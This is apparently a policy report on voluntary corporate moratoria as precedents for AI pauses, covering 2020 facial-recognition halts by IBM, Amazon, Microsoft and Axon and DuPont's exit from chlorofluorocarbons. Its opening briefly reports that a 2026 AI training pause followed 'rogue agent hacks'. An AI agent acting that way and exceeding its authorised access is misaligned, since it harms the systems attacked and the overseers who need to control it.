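# Voluntary corporate moratoria on profitable technologies as precedents for AI pauses

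## What counts as a voluntary corporate moratorium

A voluntary corporate moratorium is a company's decision to temporarily stop developing, making, selling or using a technology when no law or order requires it to. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading artificial intelligence (AI) developers, each paused part of their training (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Supporters and opponents of a longer AI pause now both cite earlier halts. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Fountain (2026) asked whether AI leaders could follow the biologists' example. Doubters answer that the best-known pause in genetics, in 1974, involved a small field and lasted only months.

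### Kinds of halt

*Halt* is the general word. It covers any decision to stop developing, making, selling or using a technology, for a time or for good, and the 2026 training pauses were halts in this sense. Some narrower terms:

- A *moratorium* is a halt that the company announces as temporary, ending on a date, on a condition or on further notice. Amazon announced one in June 2020, when it barred police from using its facial-recognition software for a year.
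- A *phase-out* is a planned, gradual and permanent end to making or selling something, such as the chemical company DuPont's exit from chlorofluorocarbons.
- A *refusal to sell* keeps a product from certain customers while the company goes on making it. Microsoft said in 2020 that it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments.
- A *delayed release* holds back a product that already exists. In 2019 OpenAI waited nine months before publishing the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text.
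- A *conditional commitment* is a promise to stop if a stated event or finding occurs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave a loose one: Anthropic, which he runs, would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be safe to build.

The terms overlap. Microsoft tied its refusal to the passage of a national law, so it was also a moratorium. A conditional commitment is a promise about a future halt, which may never come. AI companies tend to publish theirs in safety frameworks as "if-then commitments", a term in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026). Scope, end condition, number of parties, and what the company gives up distinguish the cases better than the labels do.

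Scope means the products, customers, countries and stages of work that a halt covers. The stages matter a great deal in AI. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training and uses the most computation. In it, a model learns general patterns from very large amounts of text, images or other data. *Reinforcement learning*, which usually comes later, improves a model by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its day. That level rises as the technology improves, which is why *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI without a fixed threshold of size or computing power.

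Bengio and colleagues report that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They also found that recent improvements had come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation when models are used. So a company can stop pretraining and still improve its existing models. It can also hold back a release and use the unreleased model internally. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one of the broadest proposals to block AI far more capable than people, would forbid even research into better algorithms and more efficient chips, on the grounds that capabilities can rise while training computation stays the same.

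Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but in the same essay he reports that Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model. These positions are consistent because they differ in scope. Anthropic stopped one stage of work on one model, whereas Amodei objects to stopping development as a whole. StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) calls the decision a pause, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) calls it a delay, and either word is acceptable.

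The end condition determines who decides when the halt is over. Anyone can check whether a date has passed. With a condition such as "until the model is safe enough", the company decides whether it has been met unless it names an outsider to do so. "Until further notice" leaves the decision entirely to the company, and a phase-out is permanent. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas's essay on the history of abandoned technologies, distinguishes delay from restraint, by which he means withholding a technology indefinitely. Most of the AI proposals under discussion are for delay, so a permanent exit from another product is an imperfect guide to them.

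A halt is *unilateral* if one company decides on it regardless of what its rivals do, and *collective* if several competitors or peers observe it together. (Writers on environmental policy use "unilateral" more broadly. Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, apply it to a whole industry's code of conduct because no government takes part.) A company that pauses on its own, with no express or implied agreement, is unlikely to violate American antitrust law, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), but competitors who contract with each other to pause may be restricting output, which antitrust law treats with suspicion. Some critics think that even an agreement among the leading companies would be too small. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause*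 (2026) argues that an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply.

The last feature is what the company gives up, which might be revenue, a technical lead, or only some weeks of work. It is the hardest of the four to establish. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people passed up a technology they could have expected substantial value from because it would have harmed others. That standard is demanding because it requires both a sacrifice and a particular motive, and the historical record often leaves both unclear. Maas notes in Verfassungsblog that inventors in England left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Their inaction could be mistaken for restraint. Maas also warns of the opposite mistake, in which historians assume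 that an abandoned technology never worked and overlook a decision to abandon it out of concern about its risks.

### Voluntary, costless, and free of pressure

In this report, "voluntary" means only that no law or order in force at the time of the decision required the halt. A halt can be voluntary whether or not the company lost anything by it or was under pressure to stop.

Many voluntary measures cost firms nothing. Börkey and Lévêque, who surveyed European environmental commitments for the OECD, describe "no regrets" measures, which are investments in cutting pollution that pay for themselves by saving energy and raw materials. They concluded that industries used most of their unilateral commitments to advertise such measures. Comparing a commitment with what the firms would have done anyway helps identify these cases. Critics of German industry's agreement on greenhouse gases found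 that it promised nothing beyond the improvements in energy efficiency that were already on the way. The OECD's later assessment, *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, found the environmental effectiveness of such schemes "often questionable".

A cheap halt can still do a lot of good. German firms promised to phase out chlorofluorocarbons and went beyond their targets. Börkey and Lévêque report the explanation that substitutes were available at the same price and consumers were pushing hard. The ozone layer benefits just as much when a phase-out costs firms little. But the case is rather weak evidence of what firms do when stopping is expensive, as it would be for an AI company that paused while its rivals kept going.

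A moratorium can count as voluntary even if companies adopt it under outside pressure. Such pressure seems to make commitments more serious. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in Canada in 1984, after a run of accidents had exposed companies to consumer boycotts and the threat of new laws. The Canadian scheme developed codes of practice and, from 1993, used inspection teams that included outsiders. French companies adopted a version in 1990 with no recent accident and no legislation in prospect. They reported on themselves, and Börkey and Lévêque judged that the scheme would probably change little. Both programmes were voluntary, but a definition that excluded decisions made under outside pressure would leave out the Canadian one, even though it was the stronger.

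A firm that stops selling a product a week before it expects a ban to take effect is acting voluntarily under the definition above, because it could lawfully have kept selling during that week. But it gave up at most a week of sales, and perhaps less if customers were already looking elsewhere. It makes sense to count the case as voluntary and record how small the sacrifice was. Excluding it would be a mistake, but a smaller one than treating it as proof that companies forgo profit for the public good.

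When a firm stops selling a product a week before an expected ban, the details can change whether the halt counts as voluntary. If the ban covers one country and the firm stops everywhere, it has given up much more than a week of sales. If the legislature drops the ban and the firm still stays out of the market, its halt starts to look like restraint. If it is selling again by the following week, the expected law was almost the only reason it stopped.

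### Three questions to ask of each case

The length of a halt can mean the period the company announced, the period it observed, or the time until a law required the same thing, and people often confuse the three. Suppose a company announces a twelve-month moratorium and keeps it for thirty months, but a ban with the same scope takes effect after eighteen. Only the first eighteen months are evidence of voluntary restraint, because after that the company is obeying the law.

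The evidence for the announced period is the original statement, with its date and exact wording. The evidence for the observed period is any record of the company's conduct, such as contracts, public purchasing records, production figures or a relaunch of the product. A company that never declares its halt over may still be observing it, or may have quietly dropped it. The legal date depends on when the law came into force and whom it covered, since a law can be narrower than the existing halt, in which case the rest of the halt is still voluntary.

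A promise is *credible* when outsiders have reason to expect the company to keep it even when doing so is costly. The evidence has to come from the time of the promise. A halt that lasted five years may not have been credible, because the company may never have had a good reason to break it. More useful signs are an outside inspector, a penalty for breach, or a step that would be expensive to reverse. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for AI companies' descriptions of how they could stop a system. The description should include a named person who decides, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. The paper calls an authority to stop that nobody has ever exercised "a claim, not a fact". Most of the industry codes in Börkey and Lévêque's survey would fail this test,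 since they typically set no numerical targets and made no provision for monitoring or sanctions.

When a company halts an activity, its competitors may copy the halt, ignore it, or try to win the customers the company stopped serving. *Replacement by rivals* is the share of the stopped activity that other suppliers take over. If a company stops selling 100 licences a year and its rivals sell 80 more than they otherwise would have, replacement is 80 per cent and the halt has reduced total sales by 20 licences a year. Measuring replacement requires sales or market-share figures from before and after the halt, and an estimate of what rivals would have sold anyway.

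Dates are also useful but limited evidence. When several companies stop within days of each other, the later ones may be following the first, or they may all be responding to the same scandal. Private correspondence, testimony or a stated reason can sometimes show which. The question matters particularly for AI because, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* put it, each company may be safer if all of them slow down but stands to lose if it slows down alone.

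### The three main cases

In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on supplying facial-recognition software. Amazon's limits were to last one year, Microsoft said it would wait for a national law, and IBM dropped its general-purpose product.

In March 1988, DuPont, the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, announced that it would phase them out. These chemicals, used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer. Governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production, six months earlier, but it was not yet in force.

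In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms. The pause held for about seven months, until participants at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with guidelines.

Scientists, not companies, agreed to the 1974 moratorium, so it doesn't count as a corporate moratorium. Berg and his colleagues risked some research time and perhaps credit for a discovery, but they had no sales to lose and no shareholders to answer to. The comparison is still useful because rival research groups agreed to stop together, which is what many advocates of an AI pause want companies to do.

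## Facial-recognition sales to police and how long a halt lasts

The facial-recognition halts of 2020 resemble an AI pause more closely than the chlorofluorocarbon and recombinant DNA cases, because large technology companies each decided on their own to stop supplying an AI product to police. Amazon and Microsoft have also kept their halts in writing, so anyone can compare their June 2020 announcements with their current terms.

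Facial-recognition software converts a picture of a face into a string of numbers and compares it with the numbers for other faces. One-to-one matching checks whether two pictures show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. One-to-many matching searches a database for faces that resemble the one in a picture. Detectives mostly use one-to-many matching, for example to get a list of possible suspects from a security camera still.

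A false facial-recognition match can lead police to jail the wrong person. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, on photographs of members of Congress. The service falsely matched 28 of them, disproportionately people of colour, with police mugshots, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. Amazon responded to such criticism by arguing that users need to set a suitable similarity threshold and that some false matches don't make the technology flawed.

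### Four days in June 2020

On 8 June, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, sent a letter on racial justice to five Democratic members of Congress. Most of the letter, reprinted in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, was about police misconduct and job training, but Krishna also wrote that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". He opposed anyone's use of the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and called for a national dialogue on whether police should use it.

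IBM had already stopped offering "general purpose" facial-recognition software when Krishna announced the decision. He did not define "general purpose" or give a date or condition for resuming sales. Axios reported at the time that IBM would keep supporting clients who already had the software, and ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* repeated this.

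Amazon followed on 10 June with a two-paragraph post, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. The company exempted organisations that use the software to rescue trafficking victims and find missing children, and hoped a year would give Congress enough time to write rules. Until then Amazon had stood by its police customers. Andy Jassy, who ran its cloud business, had defended their use of Rekognition in February, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*. But pressure had been building from several sides, and shareholders had voted on proposals about Rekognition on 27 May, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*.

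Amazon wrote that Congress "appears ready to take on this challenge", which was optimistic. BloombergQuint's *Amazon to Pause Use of Facial Recognition Software by Police* describes a provision in the police-reform bill Democrats had introduced that Monday against real-time facial-recognition analysis of footage from federal officers' body cameras. Local detectives could still have used the technology to search mugshots under such a provision.

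On 11 June 2020, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at an online event that the company would not sell facial recognition to American police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights" (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020). He said Microsoft was not supplying it to any of them at the time.

| | IBM, 8 June | Amazon, 10 June | Microsoft, 11 June |
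|---|---|---|---|
| Product | "General purpose" facial recognition and analysis software | Amazon's facial-recognition technology | Facial-recognition software |
| Customers | All | Police, with no country named | US police departments |
| Exceptions | Support for existing clients | Groups tracing trafficking victims and missing children | None announced |
| End | None given | After one year | When a suitable national law exists |

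IBM's halt covered the widest range of customers, but its "general purpose" wording left room for custom systems. Amazon's looked broad in every respect except duration. Microsoft's covered the smallest geographic area and had the most demanding condition for ending it.

### Amazon's moratorium grew longer and narrower

Amazon's one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition was due to end on 10 June 2021. On 18 May, the company extended it until further notice, confirming the extension "without elaborating", according to AFP. The moratorium was still in the service terms of Amazon's cloud division dated 11 May 2026 (AWS, 2026), so on paper it had lasted at least 71 months.

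Amazon's 2026 terms cover less than its June 2020 post did. The post announced a moratorium on "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology". The terms apply only to use of Rekognition's "face comparison feature" by "police departments" "in connection with criminal investigations", and they exempt searches for missing persons. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* uses archived copies of the terms to date the narrower wording. A copy from 24 June 2020 did not mention the moratorium, but by 26 June the terms included the limit to criminal investigations. That was about two weeks after the announcement, while newspapers were still describing a general ban on police use.

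Other clauses in the same terms make the moratorium's scope harder to determine. They set rules for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on a match, the agency must publicly disclose its use of facial recognition, and sustained surveillance of a specific person needs an independent review such as a warrant, except in emergencies. If the moratorium covered every such agency, these rules would apply to almost no one. They may be left over from before the moratorium, since AWS told shareholders in 2022 that it had rewritten its terms for law enforcement in early 2020, before the halt began. Alternatively, Amazon may count federal agencies as law enforcement but not as "police departments", which the terms do not define.

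In January 2024, FedScoop found an entry for Amazon's Rekognition in the US Justice Department's public list of its AI projects. The FBI was at the "initiation" stage of Project Tyr, and planned to customise Rekognition to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in images and videos. Amazon denied that it had relaxed its moratorium, and said nothing in the disclosure showed the FBI violating it. Neither Amazon nor the department would tell FedScoop whether the FBI had access to the face-matching functions.

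On this evidence, Project Tyr was not a breach. Many of Rekognition's functions do not involve faces, and according to Computer Weekly, customers need separate permissions to detect objects and to detect faces. Even the original announcement did not cover finding guns in seized videos. But outsiders had no way to check. Caitlin Seeley George of the campaign group Fight for the Future told FedScoop that companies like Amazon "can decide the barriers of what their word means".

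A US Marshals Service plan is a harder case for Amazon. The Marshals were considering Rekognition for their prisoner records, according to the Justice Department's 2025 AI inventory, which FedScoop covered in February 2026 in *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. The software would index the faces already on file and search each new entry against them to catch duplicates. This is one-to-many face matching by a law-enforcement agency, and a reader of Amazon's June 2020 post would probably have expected the moratorium to rule it out. The current terms seem to allow it, because the Marshals are arguably not a police department and checking records at intake is arguably not a criminal investigation. The project had not gone live when the department published the inventory.

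According to documents produced by a litigant named Forrest, the UK's Police National Database had run Amazon's facial recognition on millions of mugshots. Biometric Update had not verified the documents when it published *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, and Amazon denied breaching its moratorium. Without better evidence, the allegation deserves little weight.

### IBM's contracts in Britain

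IBM hardened its position at first. In September 2020 it said one-to-many matching was the kind of facial recognition most likely to be used for racial profiling, mass surveillance and other abuses, and it asked the American government for export controls. In *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, Wilding compared those statements with a contract the company signed in 2023.

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, concluded the contract with IBM's UK subsidiary on 28 June 2023, for five years with an option on three more, according to its award notice (Home Office, 2023). Of the five stages in the notice, the early ones concern fingerprints, stage 3 puts a face-matching algorithm on the platform for immigration work, and stage 5 is "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case". The Home Office first gave the value as £65.7 million. It later corrected this to £54.7 million,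 as Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics and general purpose fear* reported.

IBM had already taken a smaller contract of this kind after the letter. About two months after Krishna wrote to Congress, Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* reported a deal for a system that would let British police search their national databases, including by biometric match.

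IBM said it had kept its word. A spokesman told Wilding that the company still offered no general-purpose facial recognition and that the British platform could not take in video, which is normally needed to pick faces out of a crowd. This defence has some merit, since a system built for one government is not a product on general sale, and much of the work consists of hosting and running matching software. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International replied that no one-to-many system is compatible with human rights law. That standard is stricter than anything Krishna had promised, but it is fairly close to IBM's own warning in September 2020.

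The contract is therefore consistent with the literal wording of the 2020 letter but hard to reconcile with the reasons IBM gave for it. Archived copies suggest that IBM removed Krishna's post, which gave those reasons, from its website in early 2022, according to TechSpot.

### Microsoft added restrictions

Microsoft, by contrast, has kept its halt and added restrictions. In June 2022 the company began requiring new customers to apply for access to facial recognition and gave existing customers a year to do the same (*Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*). Its code of conduct for AI services, consolidated in February 2025, bars facial recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States". It also bars police anywhere in the world from using the services for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings, such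 as an officer's body camera on patrol.

According to Microsoft, the licence terms in use in September 2026 still banned US police departments, and a customer who breaks the ban risks immediate suspension. There is some evidence that the company has also turned business away. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reports that Microsoft refused a Californian police department that wanted real-time recognition on body and dashboard cameras.

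The code's specific ban still covers only state and local police, not the FBI or immigration agents. Its rule on mobile cameras bars foreign police from using them for live searches, but does not stop them from searching a database with a still picture. Both gaps existed in 2020, when Smith spoke only of American police departments.

### Axon and the body camera

Axon, which makes Tasers and is the main supplier of body cameras to American police, had halted a year before the others. In June 2019 its outside ethics board advised against putting face matching on body cameras, because the technology was not reliable enough and performed unequally across races. Axon accepted the advice and said it would not sell such a product for the time being. It potentially had more at stake than Microsoft, because it already supplied police with cameras and cloud storage for their footage.

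The halt held for about six and a half years. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial in which about 50 officers wore Axon cameras that could match faces against a watch list of several thousand people. Most of Axon's ethics board had resigned in 2022 over the company's plan for drones armed with Tasers. Axon described the trial as early field research, not a product launch. Its promise had concerned selling a product, so the trial did not strictly break it, but companies don't usually field-test a feature unless they are at least considering selling it.

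### What the companies gave up

By Smith's account, Microsoft gave up no current sales, but the request from California suggests that it gave up some future ones.

IBM also seems to have given up little. Press reports in June 2020 cited a person familiar with the business who said facial recognition had not brought in significant revenue, and IBM reduced its losses further by keeping its existing clients. The blogger who annotated Krishna's letter thought the halt would cost IBM some sales but win it friends in government. The blogger saw a practical motive as well as a moral one, because a company that leaves the market avoids lawsuits and boycotts.

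Amazon is the only one of the three that clearly had police customers to lose, but it has never published what they paid. The best-documented customer, the Washington County sheriff's office in Oregon, was paying about $7 a month for searches in 2019, after spending roughly $700 to load its photographs. Even a thousand customers of that size would have brought in only $84,000 a year, a negligible amount for a company with annual sales of $280 billion. Larger agencies might eventually have paid far more, and police work could have brought in other cloud business. But in June 2020 the revenue at risk was very small compared with the bad publicity.

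The term "profitable technology" fits this case only loosely. The three companies gave up a chance to sell in a market that might have become valuable, and two of them had hardly entered it.

### Police had other suppliers

On the day Microsoft announced its halt, Smith conceded that the three companies' moves would be less effective if others did not follow, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM*. American police bought mainly from specialists such as NEC of Japan, Idemia of France and Clearview AI of New York, all of which kept selling.

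An arrest in Detroit illustrates how little Amazon, IBM and Microsoft mattered to ordinary police work. Two weeks after the halts, the public learned that officers had wrongly arrested Robert Williams that January after a facial-recognition search. The software came from a contractor, DataWorks Plus, which used algorithms from two specialists, NEC and Rank One Computing. The search would have run the same way if all three companies had stopped a year earlier.

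Clearview grew fastest, or at least most visibly. By its own counts, which probably include agencies that only tried the software, it had more than 600 law-enforcement users in January 2020 and about 3,100 by 2022. There is only weak evidence that this increase was business Amazon left behind. Clearview was already growing quickly before June 2020, and it sold access to billions of pictures it had scraped from the internet, whereas Rekognition customers had to load their own photographs.

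Nobody can properly calculate how much of the halted sales rivals replaced, because Clearview and Idemia are private companies, NEC doesn't report police facial recognition separately, and Amazon hasn't released its own figures. The record does support the weaker claim that no police department that wanted facial recognition had to go without it because of the halts.

Police have continued to do business with the specialist vendors into 2025 and 2026. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a Clearview contract worth about $3.75 million in September 2025. The Marshals were also using Clearview, according to the Justice Department's list. Small vendors are still entering the market. Kimery (2026) reported in *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data* that one of them, Vidizmo, was offering to run face recognition on footage exported from Flock cameras, which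 police use to read number plates.

Some departments may not need to buy facial recognition from a vendor. Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that a Department of Homeland Security document outlines plans to give local police the face-recognition technology that federal immigration agents use. If a city's police can get the software from the federal government, a company's refusal to sell to that city won't stop them from using it unless the government's supplier refuses too.

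### Whether the halts bought time for laws

Congress never passed the law that Amazon and Microsoft said they were waiting for. In a letter signed by its vice-president Padilla, IBM had urged Congress to pass the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, which passed the House of Representatives twice but did not pass the Senate. On 25 September 2026, more than six years after Amazon gave Congress twelve months to act, five members reintroduced a bill to prohibit federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and to withhold certain grants from states without a matching ban (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). Federal agencies would need explicit permission from Congress to use such systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

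When Amazon announced its one-year halt in June 2020, Nicole Ozer of the ACLU pointed out that the threat would not disappear in a year (Security Sales & Integration, *Amazon halts police use of Facial Recognition Software for a Year*, 2020). When Amazon extended the halt, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, objected that it was still not a permanent ban on all law-enforcement use (S.T.O.P., 2021). The ACLU (2021) welcomed the extension but asked governments to end police use "regardless which company is selling it". This last criticism is the strongest, because it would hold even if Amazon had kept to the broadest reading of its promise.

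The case for the halts is that they made critics harder to dismiss, because three of the best-known technology companies had now conceded that police use needed new rules. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020) made a version of this argument about federal law, where it turned out wrong. The argument is stronger for city and state law. Boston banned its own use of the technology later in June 2020, Portland, Oregon, followed in September, and Maine passed a strict statewide law in 2021.

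It is doubtful that the companies deserve much credit for this. San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, so the movement was under way before any of the three stopped sales, and the 2020 protests put pressure on both city councils and companies. The halts also did not keep facial recognition out of use while legislators worked, because police could get it from NEC or Clearview throughout.

Some of the new rules didn't last either. Virginia restricted local police in 2021 and loosened the restriction in 2022, and New Orleans relaxed its ban after less than two years. Other places were still working out their rules in late 2026. Milwaukee's police no longer use the technology, after their own department banned it (Blake, 2026, *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee’s criminal justice*). In New Jersey, the sponsors of new bills wanted to find out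 how police were using it before deciding on restrictions (Janoski, 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*).

### Dated, conditional and open-ended halts

Amazon set an end date for its halt on facial-recognition sales to police, Microsoft set a condition for ending its own, and IBM set neither. Amazon's halt was not the shortest, even though it had an end date. Amazon's and Microsoft's terms both still included their halts in 2026, and IBM maintained in 2023 that its own still held.

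The expiry date on Amazon's one-year moratorium forced a decision, which the other two arrangements did not. In the spring of 2021, journalists and campaigners knew when the year would end, and Amazon had to renew the moratorium or be seen to drop it. Renewing it "until further notice" removed that pressure. Since then, Amazon has faced no deadline to explain why the moratorium continues, what would end it, or whether it covers the Marshals' project. A series of one-year renewals would have kept the moratorium in place just as long and given outsiders five more occasions to ask.

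Microsoft's condition is useful because the company can't fulfil it alone. If it started selling to American police tomorrow, anyone could point out that the national law did not exist. But the phrase "grounded in human rights" weakens the condition, because Microsoft would judge whether a given law qualified. Nobody knows what the law would contain, and Congress could meet the condition by banning police use outright, which would release Microsoft from its promise but still prevent the sales. Since no such law has passed, the conditional halt has worked as an open-ended one.

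A company with an open-ended halt like IBM's never has to announce a return, so it is hard to tell when it has broken its word. The argument over IBM's British contract became one about what "general purpose" meant. Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons also had no end date, and the company deleted it in 2025.

Still, money probably explains more about how long these halts lasted than the form of the end clause does. Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had little to gain from going back to American police departments and could expect a week of bad press if they did. When more valuable business came along, such as a £54.7 million government contract or face matching on cameras that Axon already sold, the companies concerned decided that their promises did not cover it, which they could do because the promises were loose about scope. A company that can decide afterwards what its halt covers can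 keep the halt going for years while giving up almost nothing.

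## DuPont's exit from chlorofluorocarbons and whether it was voluntary

DuPont had more to lose in 1988 than Amazon, Microsoft or IBM had in 2020. In the mid-1970s it owned more than half of American production capacity for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). But CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, or roughly $600 million, and Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* describes their profit margins as below average.

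CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn or corrode, they are barely toxic, and they were cheap, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and plastic foam, and to clean circuit boards. They are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a further reaction, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. The effect fades slowly because CFC-12, a common refrigerant, stays in the atmosphere for about 140 years, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting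 substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

### The promise of 1975

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the hypothesis that CFCs were destroying ozone. Nobody had yet measured any loss. Raymond McCarthy, a DuPont vice-president, told Congress that the idea was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990).

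On 30 June 1975, DuPont made a conditional promise in a New York Times advertisement, which Greenpeace quotes in *Du Pont*, a hostile history of the company's conduct. If "reputable evidence" showed that some of these chemicals caused a health hazard by depleting ozone, DuPont wrote, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". The company was also asking Congress and regulators to wait two or three years while scientists settled the question, and legislators could wait more comfortably if DuPont was going to stop of its own accord.

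Customers began moving away from CFCs sooner. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would take CFCs out of its spray cans. Other consumer-goods companies followed, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that this put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. CFC releases from American aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978). Much of the change had therefore happened before the federal ban on most aerosol uses began in October 1978.

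Most European governments did not copy the ban. ICI of Britain and Atochem of France kept selling CFCs for spray cans, while DuPont and the other American producers lost sales equal to an estimated 20 per cent of the global market. They now had more factory capacity than they needed, and CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for over a decade.

DuPont meanwhile spent about $70 million looking for CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. According to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, it had identified a promising chlorine-free refrigerant, HFC-134a, by 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Around 1981 the research stopped across the industry. Dugoua (2023) explains in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that producers expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little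 sign of further regulation. The EPA had proposed in 1980 to restrict the remaining uses of CFCs, but DuPont helped organise a lobby group against the plan, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and the incoming Reagan administration had no interest in pursuing it. The scientific evidence for serious ozone loss also seemed to be weakening, as the US National Academy of Sciences had lowered its forecast of the eventual loss from 16 per cent to 2 to 4 per cent by 1983.

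Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". He was probably right. A refrigerator maker that could still buy CFCs from Allied-Signal, the second-largest American producer, had no reason to pay DuPont several times the price for a substitute.

### Twenty days in March 1988

In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted it, and researchers argued about the cause for two more years. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began a review of the evidence. CFC use was growing again, especially in car air conditioning and foam. They found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested, and recommended holding production at its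 existing level. Senior managers agreed, and in September 1986 DuPont publicly supported an international limit, which broke the industry's united front.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later, on 16 September 1987. It required developed countries to cut production of the main CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998 and restricted trade in them with countries that did not join. DuPont supported the treaty but would have preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. It still maintained that the science justified a limit on production but not an immediate cut.

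In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. Heckert refused on 4 March. He wrote that the company stood by its 1975 promise, but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

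DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available, and its officials said the main ones were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Some of its customers set a deadline. In April, 15 makers of foam egg cartons and fast-food boxes agreed to give up the most destructive CFCs by the end of the year, and the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* noted that DuPont had given no timetable.

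### Who decided that the condition was met

DuPont itself decided what counted as "reputable evidence", because its 1975 advertisement named no outside referee, no amount of ozone loss and no deadline for a review. The phrase could have meant a laboratory result, a forecast from a computer model or a measured decline in the ozone layer, and the company settled on the last, which was the most demanding. In 1979 it dismissed the forecasts, arguing that nobody had ever detected any depletion. Heckert was still using a version of this argument in March 1988, when he wrote in a letter that there was no measure of how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change.

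Waiting for measured damage is risky when the gas lasts for a century, because by the time instruments detect a decline in ozone, the air already holds enough chlorine for decades of further loss. But DuPont had some reason for caution early on. If it had stopped production in 1980 because of the forecast of 16 per cent ozone loss, it would have seen the academy cut that figure to a quarter of its size or less within three years. The caution is much harder to defend after the autumn of 1987, months before Heckert's refusal, when research aircraft found chlorine monoxide, a product of the ozone-destroying reaction, in the Antarctic ozone hole.

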